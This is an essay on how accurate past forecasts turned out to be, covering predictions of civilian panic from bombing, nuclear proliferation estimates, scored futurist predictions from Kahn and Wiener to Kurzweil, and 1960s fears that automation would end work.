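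Germany was a better test of the theory than Britain, where the bombing was much lighter than expected. Allied bombing killed roughly 400,000 German civilians, a number of the same order as the British forecast. After the war the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large official inquiry, interviewed several thousand Germans. It found that bombing had made people depressed and defeatist, but that most had gone on working, and that the most heavily bombed towns were not much more demoralised than those bombed moderately. Hitler's government lasted until Allied armies had overrun the country. Italy came closer to the prediction, since Mussolini fell six days after the first big raid on Rome in July 1943. But the Allies had landed in Sicily two weeks before his fall, and the king and Mussolini's own colleagues, rather than a frightened crowd, removed him.

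Officials planned for corpses and hysteria but paid little attention to homelessness. For every civilian killed, about 35 people lost the use of their homes, and by June 1941 more than two million people had lost theirs. The fear created by the forecasts probably also made the British government readier to give way at Munich in 1938, though historians disagree about how much. Titmuss quotes Churchill's view that in any quarrel with Hitler, ministers had to picture "frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter" in London.

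### One world or none

The atomic bomb gave air forces the destructive power that planners had wrongly attributed to them in the 1930s, and several famous thinkers concluded that the system of separate states could not survive it. "One world or none" became a slogan among atomic scientists in 1946. The philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would fall back into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single government would unite the world and hold all the major weapons. By the end of 2000 none of them had happened. Russell had left out the possibility that rival states would keep their bombs and not use them, which George Orwell had described in 1945.

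The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists in 1960 that if the arms race continued and more states joined it, some of the bombs would go off within ten years at most, through accident, folly or madness. He treated this as a matter of statistics and called it a certainty. The race did continue and China joined it in 1964, but no nuclear weapon has exploded since Nagasaki except in tests. But in 1966 and 1968 American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain and Greenland, and the conventional explosives in some of the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium.

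Snow's reasoning was sound in form, since any constant yearly risk, however small, becomes a near-certainty over a long enough time, but he overestimated the risk. If "certainty" means 99%, his forecast implies a chance of about 37% every year, and a decade without an explosion is strong evidence against that. It is much weaker evidence that the risk is negligible. If the risk had been 1% a year, the chance of no explosion in the 81 years since 1945 would be about 44%.

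In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He also spoke of a possible 25. Five countries had tested a nuclear weapon by 1970, and Israel had probably built one without testing it. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

### Yusuf's survey of sixty years of estimates

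Kennedy's was one of many such forecasts. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a paper for the Washington research institute Brookings, compares forecasts from declassified American intelligence estimates and the published work of independent experts with what happened. Moeed Yusuf, then a security researcher at Boston University, does not count hits and misses, and few of the forecasts he cites came with a probability, unlike the 25-year proliferation forecasts that Tetlock collected from experts. His verdict therefore depends on judgement, but most of the errors he documents are too large for that to matter.

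Forecasts of how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons were too pessimistic for most of the period, and independent experts were more pessimistic than intelligence agencies. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton predicted that there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995. If every country that was once a leading suspect had built a bomb, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers when Yusuf wrote in 2009. At various times, forecasters thought Sweden, West Germany and Japan were certain to acquire nuclear weapons, but none of them did.

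Yet every state that built a bomb had first appeared on a list of suspects. Most countries on these lists never built one, but the lists were much better than guesses. In 1975 the CIA named ten countries with the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. Only Pakistan and South Africa did so. North Korea, the only other country to build a bomb since then, was not on that list. But ten countries picked at random from the 150 or so in the world would usually have included none of the three.

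Dates were harder to get right than names.

| Country | Date of the American estimate | Expected first test | Actual first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1946 | 1950–53 | 1949 |
| Soviet Union | 1948 | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest | 1949 |
| China | 1957 | After 1967 | 1964 |
| China | 1960 | 1962–64 | 1964 |
| India | 1963 | 1967–68 | 1974 |

The CIA repeated its 1948 estimate of the Soviet programme five days before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. In 1960 analysts correctly predicted the year of China's first test, but they moved away from that estimate in 1962, when they thought a cut in Soviet aid might delay a test by several years. They also expected China to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium.

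Yusuf's main explanation is that early forecasters treated technology as the driver of proliferation and neglected intent. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was able to. But Canada had not made them, although it had been able to since 1957, according to Beaton and the science writer John Maddox. Most forecasters listed the countries with enough reactors, engineers and money, and then treated the list as a prediction without arguing that those countries would choose to build weapons.

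A month before Kennedy's press conference, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, sent him a memorandum naming eight countries that might go nuclear within a decade and rating how much each wanted the bomb. McNamara rated China's motivation as high and Israel's as moderate to high, and those were the two that built weapons within that period. He wrongly rated Egypt's motivation as equal to Israel's, and he rated India's as low or unclear eleven years before its first nuclear test. The ratings were still a better guide than the list of countries, but Kennedy gave the public only large totals.

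Attention to motives did not by itself make forecasts accurate. In 1962 Beaton and Maddox argued that governments could be persuaded not to build bombs, and gave India, Sweden, Israel and Canada as examples of countries that would hold back. Only two of them did. After China tested its bomb, Beaton published his forecast of 32 in 1966. American intelligence estimates rose in a similar way. In 1966 they showed only India as close to a bomb, but in 1975, a year after India's test, the CIA had its list of ten. Yusuf finds a third wave of alarm after 2003, when investigators exposed the black market in nuclear technology run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Each time, a single event changed forecasts for dozens of countries that had nothing to do with it.

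American intelligence often overestimated Soviet weapons. In 1957 it estimated that the Soviet Union might have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when it actually had four. In the 1960s analysts expected as many as 7,000 launchers for shooting down missiles, and the Soviet Union ended up with about 100. Analysts did underestimate Soviet medium-range missiles throughout the Cold War, and the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb earlier than predicted. But estimates of long-range missiles, which could reach the United States, were nearly always too high. Analysts tend to err on the high side because underestimating a threat may lose a war, while overestimating it only wastes money. That caution is reasonable for planning, but it makes the estimates poor forecasts.

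The forecasters got one large question right. Almost all of them expected that no new nuclear power would catch up with the United States and the Soviet Union, and none did. Some made an exception only for China, whose buildup has come much later and with far fewer weapons than they expected. In 1999 a congressional committee relayed a forecast that China could have more than 1,000 warheads on long-range missiles by 2015. The intelligence agencies estimated that year that it would have tens of missiles able to reach the United States, which was about right.

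### Yusuf's own forecast for 2020

Yusuf ended by predicting the state of nuclear weapons in 2020. Because past forecasts had so consistently overestimated how far the weapons would spread, he expected modest proliferation at most, with no large chain reaction in Asia. He also expected a steady decline in American and Russian warheads, small nuclear forces elsewhere and no disarmament.

This was mostly right. Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, counted nine nuclear states in September 2020, the same nine as when Yusuf wrote. South Korea and Japan had not built their own bombs in response to North Korea's. American and Russian stockpiles had kept shrinking, though more slowly than in the 1990s. India and Pakistan had each grown to about 150 warheads, more than double what Yusuf reported but far fewer than the thousands held by the United States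 and Russia.

His other predictions did worse or are hard to judge. He thought that either access to civilian nuclear power would shrink or inspections would become stricter. Iran accepted much stricter inspections in 2015, but neither change happened generally. He also expected nuclear terrorism to become an "increasingly important" menace. That prediction is too vague to score, and nobody has carried out such an attack.

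Yusuf's forecast was in effect a slightly adjusted no-change baseline over eleven years. His choice of 2020 also made the forecast look more accurate than 2025 would have, because China's arsenal roughly doubled between those years and he had pictured the other powers as content with small forces.

### Can a warning prevent what it predicts?

Kennedy's warning was conditional, which is a serious objection to counting it as a failure. He said "unless we are successful", and governments then did a great deal to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They banned most nuclear tests in 1963, and in 1968 they agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The United States promised to defend its allies, which gave them less need for a bomb, and threatened penalties against countries that tried to build one. Brewer and colleagues think these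 three barriers (treaties, guarantees and penalties) help to explain why there are only nine nuclear states. The effect is well documented in some countries, such as South Korea and Taiwan, which both started weapons programmes and gave them up under American pressure.

The forecasts may have helped bring about these policies. Yusuf thinks that intelligence estimates from the late 1950s, which suggested that arms control could slow the spread of the bomb, may have encouraged Kennedy and his successor Lyndon Johnson to pursue arms control. If so, anyone who compared only the prediction and the result would mistake a good warning for a bad forecast.

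However, this argument doesn't explain every failed warning. The Soviet Union had 496 fewer missiles in 1961 than predicted because the Americans had miscounted, not because the warning had stopped it from building them. Alarm about the "missile gap" helped to justify a large American build-up, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more than a thousand long-range missiles. A warning can therefore help to cause what it predicts, as well as prevent it.

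Even with nuclear weapons, warnings can only partly explain why the predictions failed. Yusuf reports that most countries on the lists of predicted nuclear states never began a weapons programme. He overstates this a little, since Sweden worked on a bomb into the 1960s. American protection may also be why countries such as West Germany did not want one. But warnings are unlikely to have stopped countries that had no protector and had shown no interest in a bomb, and Beaton's list of future nuclear states included Austria, Finland and Indonesia.

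A warning is more likely to have prevented what it predicted if the forecaster stated the condition in advance, people acted on it, and there is evidence that their action changed somebody's decision. Kennedy's warning meets the first two criteria, and the evidence for the third is fairly good. Snow's warning was also conditional, and in 1962 the United States began fitting coded locks to some of its nuclear weapons. The locks may have prevented an explosion, but nobody can identify a case where they did. The forecast of deaths from bombing led to shelters and evacuation, which saved lives, but there is little sign that the predicted mass panic was about to happen and that official measures stopped it. Bloch's warning helped bring about the Hague peace conference of 1899 but did not prevent the First World War.

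There are still nine nuclear states in 2026: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The arrangements that limited the number are under strain. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 to stop Iran from getting a weapon, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Brewer and colleagues warned in 2020 that such pressures would build over the next ten to twenty years. They named seven trends, including allies' falling trust in American protection and the weakening effect of sanctions, and looked closely at South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. None of the three has built a bomb so far. The warning can't be fully judged until the 2030s, but it will be easier to judge than Kennedy's because it states its conditions. If the trends continue and there are still nine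 nuclear states in 2040, the forecasters will have been wrong about what limits the number, though the warning may have worked if governments reverse the trends first.

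## Professional futurists: predictions made from 1964 to 1997

In the 1960s some of the people who had studied nuclear war for the American government began forecasting other subjects too, and long-range forecasting became a profession. In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published a large Delphi study for RAND, in which panels of experts estimated when future developments would occur in automation, space travel and weapons, as well as in population growth and the prevention of war. Herman Kahn, RAND's best-known nuclear strategist, had left in 1961 to help found the Hudson Institute. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which made Kahn the leading figure in what people were starting to call futurology.

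Futurists soon reached a much larger public with Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) and John Naisbitt's *Megatrends* (1982), which sold millions of copies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has published predictions with specific dates since 1990. These writers are best known for their predictions about machines, but they also wrote a lot about politics and society.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
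|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | The United States and the Soviet Union will still be the two superpowers in 2000 | Wrong: the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 |
| Jacque Fresco, a designer, in *Looking Forward*, 1969 | In the twenty-first century computers will run the economy, and money, laws and nationalism will disappear | No sign of it after a quarter of the century |
| Toffler, 1970 | Between 1995 and 2020, temporary teams will replace top-down bureaucracies in companies and governments | Wrong for most large organisations |
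| Naisbitt, 1982 | Representative democracy will give way to participatory democracy | Too vague to judge |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | By 2019 the basic needs of the underclass will be met | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | By 2019 personal privacy will be a major political issue | Right |

Alvin Toffler and his wife and collaborator, Heidi, later claimed to have predicted the break-up of the Soviet Union and the reunification of Germany. Such claims are hard to test, because an author of several long books about broad trends can usually find a passage that fits whatever happened. Researchers who wanted to score futurists have therefore looked for lists of specific predictions.

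### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

*The Year 2000* lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with experience in science and industry to grade each forecast independently as "Bingo" (1), "Okay" (2), "Not Yet" (3), "Oops" (4) or "What?" (5). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45% met this standard.

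Albright sorted the innovations into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, while no other field reached much more than half. The panel gave its best grades to cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes and new uses for lasers. It gave its worst to human hibernation, the use of nuclear explosives for mining and cheap defences against ballistic missiles. Albright argues that forecasters did better on computers and communications because these had already been improving and getting cheaper for years by 1967, which gave them a trend to follow.

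Kahn and Wiener also indicated how confident they were, which few forecasters of the time did. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. They added 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would accept odds between five to one against and five to one on. Muehlhauser infers that they must have given each of the first 100 a chance of more than 83%. If they gave each one 90% and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which "great likelihood" could mean as little as 65%. That would improve the score to about 0.29, still worse than 0.25.

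The 45% is harder to interpret because nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely each innovation was, so there is no baseline. Some items, such as new ways of keeping fit, were also worded so loosely that the judges disagreed widely about whether they had happened. But the overconfidence doesn't depend on a baseline, and it is severe on any reading of what Kahn and Wiener wrote.

### Experts, trends and long horizons

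Albright's study tested one list from one book, while analysts at The Tauri Group, a defence contractor, compared forecasts from many sources to find out which methods worked best. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, examined nine attributes of a forecast, including its method, its subject and how far ahead it looked. They had 310 forecasts with known outcomes, according to New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late.

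Only the method and the horizon made a significant difference. Quantitative forecasts were the most accurate. Forecasts based on asking experts were the most likely to describe events that happened at all, but their timing was often wrong. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those that looked further ahead. The contractor repeated the exercise on 1,055 forecasts in 2012, and short-range forecasts again did best.

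The same firm, by then called Bryce, did the evaluation for Open Philanthropy that marked a forecast about antennas wrong because it came true too early. In that evaluation, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) determined the outcomes of 435 forecasts from 16 documents that looked at least ten years ahead, using the same scoring rule as before. Mullins then removed 12 extreme misses and compared the forecasting methods with a random guess, which would succeed 21% of the time.

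| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded | Happened at all | Average error in timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years |

(The average error covers only the events that happened.)

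Experts came last at predicting both whether something would happen and when, while Fye and colleagues found the opposite on the first point. But nearly all of these expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, and some of its failures are debatable. For example, its panel expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. The scorers noted that the bazooka had been in use since 1942, so they were probably misreading the forecast, but they still counted it as a failure. One panel scored this way isn't enough to show whether experts are good at predicting what will happen.

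Much of the success of quantitative trends also comes from one document, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which supplied 28 of the 80 quantitative forecasts and half of the successes. About 37% of the other quantitative forecasts succeeded, which is no better than the models did. The results in the table therefore depend on a few documents as much as on the methods.

Mullins concludes that every method beat a random guess, but the statistical test does not support this for expert opinion, which scored 17% against 21% for a guess. The test could only show whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, so the lack of a significant shortfall is not evidence that expert opinion did better. The other four methods in the table clearly beat the guess.

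Mullins found no decline in accuracy at longer horizons. Forecasts succeeded 34% of the time at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond 20 years. Mullins's 37% gives a more optimistic picture of long-range forecasting than Fye's 14%, although the same firm produced both numbers with the same rule.

Part of the explanation is that Mullins had no forecasts shorter than ten years, so the study would miss a fall in accuracy that happened mostly within the first decade. The scoring rule also gets easier as the horizon gets longer, because a ten-year forecast has a window of seven calendar years in which to come true and a thirty-year forecast has nineteen. In Mullins's model of a random guess, the event is equally likely in any of 59 years, so a guess succeeds about 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. The 21% is an average over all horizons. Compared with chance at the same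 horizon, the ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well, while those for more than 20 years did only slightly better. Mullins's figures therefore fit the view that forecasting skill declines at longer horizons.

The two studies still report very different success rates for long-range forecasts, 14% and 33%. Open Philanthropy chose Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigour, which may have raised the rate. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts for more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so their "long-range" forecasts mostly had narrower windows.

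### Weapons for 2020

Kott and Perconti found long-range predictions to be much more accurate. They worked at the US Army Research Laboratory and collected 81 statements about ground warfare technology in 2020 from five works written between 1991 and 2000: a think-tank report, a magazine article, a scholar's book, papers from an army study group and a novel. Ten senior army scientists rated the statements they felt qualified to judge on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). The average score was 0.76.

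As in Albright's study, predictions about information technology were more accurate than the rest. The 38 statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Statements about sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons that fire at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

The 0.76 isn't comparable with Fye's 14%, although Kott and Perconti put them side by side. Their scientists counted a technology as available if, by 2020, any advanced country had built and qualified a working system, somebody was selling it, or an army was trying it out. It didn't have to be in wide use, and a forecast lost no points if the technology arrived early. Kott and Perconti deliberately tested only claims about capability, because whether an army buys a weapon depends on politics and on whether there is a war. They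 also admit that they could not count the technologies that nobody in the 1990s had predicted, so a forecaster could score well and still miss the most important weapon of the period.

Ralph Peters's *The War in 2020* (1991), the novel in the collection, predicted weapons better than politics. Kott and Perconti took 12 statements about weapons from it and call the accuracy of some of them "uncanny". Peters was an army intelligence officer, so he presumably knew what was in development. But in the plot, American troops go to Central Asia to help the Soviet Union fight Islamic rebels armed by Japan. The Soviet Union dissolved the year the book came out, and Japan is still an American ally. The scoring excluded strategic issues, so these errors did not affect the result.

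### A book about 2025

Some futurists have scored their own forecasts. Andy Hines worked on a 1997 book by Joseph Coates and others about the world of 2025. Eighteen large organisations paid for it and wanted a best guess rather than a range of scenarios, so the team made 107 forecasts and called most of them highly probable. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009), Hines rated how each was doing. He later put the team's accuracy at about 67%.

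Now that 2025 has passed, some of the ratings look generous. Hines rated a forecast that energy use per head in advanced nations would fall by a third from its 1990 level as "on track," while conceding that "if present trends continue, this will not happen by 2025." The trends did continue, and energy use per head in the rich countries as a group fell by much less than a third. He also rated factory-built housing as on track to become the norm in advanced nations, but in most of them it is still a minority of new homes.

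The most political of these examples is the team's forecast that all the advanced nations would have universal online surveys and voting by 2025, with some places using it to elect leaders. Hines thought that Florida's trouble with paper ballots in 2000 had helped prepare people for online voting and that they would come to trust it as they had online banking. Estonia has let citizens vote online in national elections since 2007, but hardly any other advanced country has followed, largely because security experts advise against it. The technology has existed for decades, so the forecast was wrong about adoption.

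Hines was too harsh on at least one forecast. The team had expected machines whose learning would "mimic or surpass human learning", and in 2009 Hines thought that surpassing people was behind schedule. By 2025, AI systems were outperforming most people at many tasks. Some of the team's other forecasts, such as a worldwide broadband network and useful machine translation, have also come true. This fits the findings of Albright and of Kott and Perconti that information technology was the easiest subject to forecast.

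Hines argues that accuracy is the wrong standard, because futurists want to make clients think differently about the future. But he admits that futurists have little incentive to revisit old forecasts, and that changing the subject when a client asks about accuracy doesn't always work. He writes that he was disappointed to reread Albright, a former client, whose outside panel had been much harsher on Kahn and Wiener.

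### Three per cent or fifty

The software engineer Dan Luu was the harshest outside judge. To avoid picking the futurists himself, he started with Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, then scored the predictions that were specific enough and had come due. Kurzweil got 7% right. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right in roughly the first half of a 1997 book, and the business author Patrick Dixon got 10% right in a 1998 book. Luu found Toffler and Naisbitt too vague to score, though he thought Naisbitt had the better general sense of where things were going.

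Luu blames the errors on "big ideas", his term for forecasting from a single idea. Kurzweil's big idea was that progress in technology speeds itself up. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, so remaining lifespans would stop shrinking. According to Luu, the actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and growth was slowing. Luu thinks Kurzweil rounded up the evidence to fit his theory. Pessimists made the same kind of mistake. The biologist Paul Ehrlich began a 1968 book by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed this to "the 1970s and 1980s".

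This may be consistent with Mullins's finding that trend extrapolation was the best method. The trend forecasts that Mullins scored were mostly about things like city populations, farming and spacecraft, where the forecasters had good data on the quantity itself. Kurzweil, the most famous extrapolator, instead applied the growth of computing power to lifespans, education, driving and business, and usually expected the growth to accelerate.

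Luu also looked at people who had done better. Steve Yegge, a programmer, made nine checkable predictions about computing in 2004 and got about half right. The economist Bryan Caplan says he has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims. One political bet, made in 2008, was that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won it by a month. Luu found that the accurate forecasters knew their subject in detail and studied their own mistakes.

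This comparison is weaker evidence than the scores. Luu admits that he chose the good forecasters from memory, which could bias the comparison. Yegge was also predicting his own industry, mostly five to ten years ahead, while the futurists were predicting nearly everything, often 20 years ahead. Caplan's perfect record depends on choosing which claims to bet against. Any of these differences could explain the gap, even if big ideas played no part. But Luu reached his conclusion before he read Tetlock's, and their conclusions agree although they studied very different people.

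Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, came to a much kinder view. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that people are bad at predicting such things. In 2022 he commissioned a small firm, Arb Research, to score the predictions in the non-fiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, so he couldn't be accused of picking people known for being right. Arb's staff collected about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, extracted the predictions and scored them with the help of paid contractors. They offered readers five dollars for each error they found.

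Karnofsky focused on predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. By his account, Asimov and Clarke each got about half of theirs right, and Heinlein about 35%. He thought Asimov's successes were the most impressive because they were detailed and not obvious in advance. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, called the three writers' record not great but not terrible, and Karnofsky called it "fine".

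Luu objects that Karnofsky left out the answers Arb had marked "ambiguous or near miss", because a near miss is still a miss. Luu also would not have counted some of the "unambiguously right" answers as predictions. One was a series of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting, which no event could have proved wrong. Arb noted that the predictions were usually very vague and that almost none named a technology, a date and a measure. Karnofsky accepted that there was no good benchmark for calling a record fine, and that other people might read the same results differently.

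Even after these corrections, Luu thinks the three novelists did significantly better than the futurists he scored himself. They may have been better forecasters, but loosely worded predictions are also easier to get right. Luu's figures measure how often a futurist's statement came true as written and on time, so they are more useful to anyone who wants to rely on a particular prediction. Arb's figures come closer to measuring whether a writer had a reasonable picture of the distant future, and half right is a respectable result on that easier test.

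### How the judge changes the score

Kurzweil's record shows how much depends on the judge, because several people have scored it.

| Judge | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, made since the 1990s | 78% correct, or 86% including those that were a year or two out |
| Volunteers organised by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong | 105 for the year 2019 | 12% of all marks were "true", but only 3 predictions had an average mark that rounds to "true" |
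| Luu | 59 with dates, from Wikipedia's list | 7% correct |

The gap between 86% and 7% comes mainly from how strictly each judge read the words. The sets of predictions overlap only in part, but that can't explain the gap, because Luu scored the list that Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86%. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized ones were in use. A generous judge might have given credit for the general idea that computers would shrink.

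The measured accuracy also depends on how the marks are combined. Armstrong's volunteers graded each prediction from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and 12% of all their marks were "true". Because the volunteers skipped questions as they liked, Luu thinks this figure means little. When he averaged the marks for each prediction instead, only three of the 105 came out as true and 32 as false.

The four predictions Luu counted as successes were also mostly safe bets, such as continued world economic growth and the wide use of cochlear implants. Neither required Kurzweil's theory of accelerating progress. Luu argues that a forecaster who mixes safe predictions with wild ones should not get credit for boldness when only the safe ones come true.

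Whether a prediction counts as correct can depend on how late it is allowed to be. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 computers would be making their own art and music, and that people would be starting to form deep relationships with artificial personalities. Luu marked the prediction about art wrong, which was fair for 2019. But by 2025 millions of people were making pictures and songs with AI, and many had chatbot companions. Fye and Mullins allowed a twenty-year forecast to be six years late, so both predictions would probably count as successes under their rule. Most of the others, such as unbounded life expectancy by 2011, would still count as failures.

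A computer program might apply one standard to everyone. Jonny Spicer tried this for Sage, a forecasting organisation, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*. Spicer asked language models to extract the predictions from an article Asimov had written for the *Toronto Star* and score them on Arb's scale. Arb's staff had found 14 predictions and the model found 15. Ten of these matched, and seven of those received the same score.

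That level of agreement is encouraging for a first attempt, but the test was very small. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article on different runs, and Spicer reports a run of a steadier model that he considered representative. He also adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, because the model had generally scored more harshly. The agreement shows that a model can learn to imitate Arb's judges, but not whether their standard was better than Luu's.

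### How few of the scored forecasts were about politics

These studies cover about a thousand forecasts, but hardly any of them are political-effect claims.

| Study | What it scored | Political forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 technical innovations in nine fields | No field for politics |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 technology forecasts | None by design |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts on technology, economics, population, energy, environment and natural resources | No category for politics |
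| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about ground warfare technology | Strategic issues left out |
| Luu, on Kurzweil | 59 dated predictions | A handful |
| Hines | 107 forecasts in eight categories | At least two of the categories, "worldwide tensions" and "public issues and values" |

The researchers had good reasons for these choices, because political effects are hard to check. Mullins also excluded causal forecasts ("because of X, Y will happen"), since nobody can verify the "because". But claims about political effects usually take this form. "The telephone will end war" is both a forecast that war will end and a claim about why, so Mullins would have excluded it without checking whether wars had stopped.

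Several forecasters in Mullins's data made predictions about the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia for years after both states had ceased to exist. Mullins lists these names with other outdated terms, such as gross national product, and says the forecasters could not have anticipated the change. That may be true, but the end of the Soviet Union was among the largest political events of the period, and it appears in the study only as a scoring difficulty. The document most concerned with world politics, the US National Intelligence Council's 2000 report *Global Trends 2015*, contributed one forecast whose outcome was verified, and that forecast failed.

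Similarly, the model in Spicer's test missed four of the predictions that Arb's staff had found in Asimov's article. Two of these were that governments would adopt policies to discourage births and that birth rates would fall towards replacement level. Spicer suspects the model left the four out because he had told it to extract only predictions related to technology.

Luu's scoring of Kurzweil includes three social and political predictions. He marked the prediction of continued economic growth right. He marked two others wrong: that the basic needs of the poor would be met, and that surveillance of public places and workplaces would be universal and privacy a major political issue. Privacy did become a political issue, but surveillance is universal only in some public places in some countries. Three predictions are too few to support a conclusion, and the correct one was a forecast that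 a long-running trend would continue.

George Wise's study of predictions from 1890 to 1940 found that forecasts of technology's effects were less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself. No closely comparable study covers this period. The nearest evidence is Mullins's result for economics, a subject that depends heavily on wars, governments and public policy. Only 17 of the 91 economic forecasts succeeded, or about 18%, which is the lowest rate of the six subjects and slightly below the rate expected from random guessing. More than half of these forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did worse than trends and models, so the method may partly explain the low rate. The rate was 41% for population, where most of the people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born.

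## Automation and the end of work: predictions made from 1964 to 2013

Few of the economic forecasts that researchers have scored were about politics, but one old economic forecast predicts that machines will replace workers, people without wages will be unable to buy what the machines make, and the political order will break down. This fear spread widely in the United States in the early 1960s, when computers entered factories and offices, and again after 2010, when machine learning improved quickly.

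### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. Its members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the socialist writer Michael Harrington and the student leader Tom Hayden. The three revolutions were in automation, nuclear weapons and civil rights, but the memorandum was mostly about automation.

The committee argued that computers and self-regulating machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. Americans got most of their income from jobs, so those who lost them would live on small benefits and buy little. Firms would then sell less and lay off more workers. The committee proposed to break this cycle by giving every family an adequate income as a right, whether or not anyone in it worked.

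"The Triple Revolution" (1964) gave no date, but it predicted that the changes it described would force radical measures "in the very near future" and said the problem could not wait three or four generations. Without such measures it predicted "unprecedented economic and social disorder", and it warned that leaving the change to the market might bring political chaos.

The committee's main evidence was that unemployment had stayed at 5.5% or more so far in the 1960s while output per hour was growing unusually fast. By its count, private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added in 1957–62 through its own efforts. It expected productivity to grow faster still. If computers also spread through services, it expected no significant growth in private jobs in the coming years.

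Instead, private employers added more than nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969, and unemployment fell to 3.5%. Productivity growth slowed sharply after 1973. The committee had also expected no substantial drop in unemployment among Black Americans, but the rate for non-white workers fell from nearly 10% in 1964 to about 6% in 1969. It rose to about 14% in the recession of 1975.

The predicted disorder did come, with riots in Los Angeles in 1965, in Newark and Detroit in 1967, and in more than a hundred cities after the murder of Martin Luther King in 1968. Congress had not adopted a guaranteed income, so the committee could say that the condition for its prediction had been met. But national unemployment was falling when the riots happened, so the collapse of jobs that was supposed to cause the disorder had not taken place.

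Technology may still have played a part. Cotton-picking machines and other farm equipment had pushed many Black workers off the land, and these workers reached the cities just as factories were cutting the semi-skilled jobs they could have filled. The committee had reported teenage unemployment above 50% in some ghettos. National totals did not show this kind of damage, which came more from farm machinery than from computers.

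### The commission's answer

In August 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to study technological unemployment. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the commission was meant to end fears of such unemployment, and noted that only two of its fourteen members were economists. The others included the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson.

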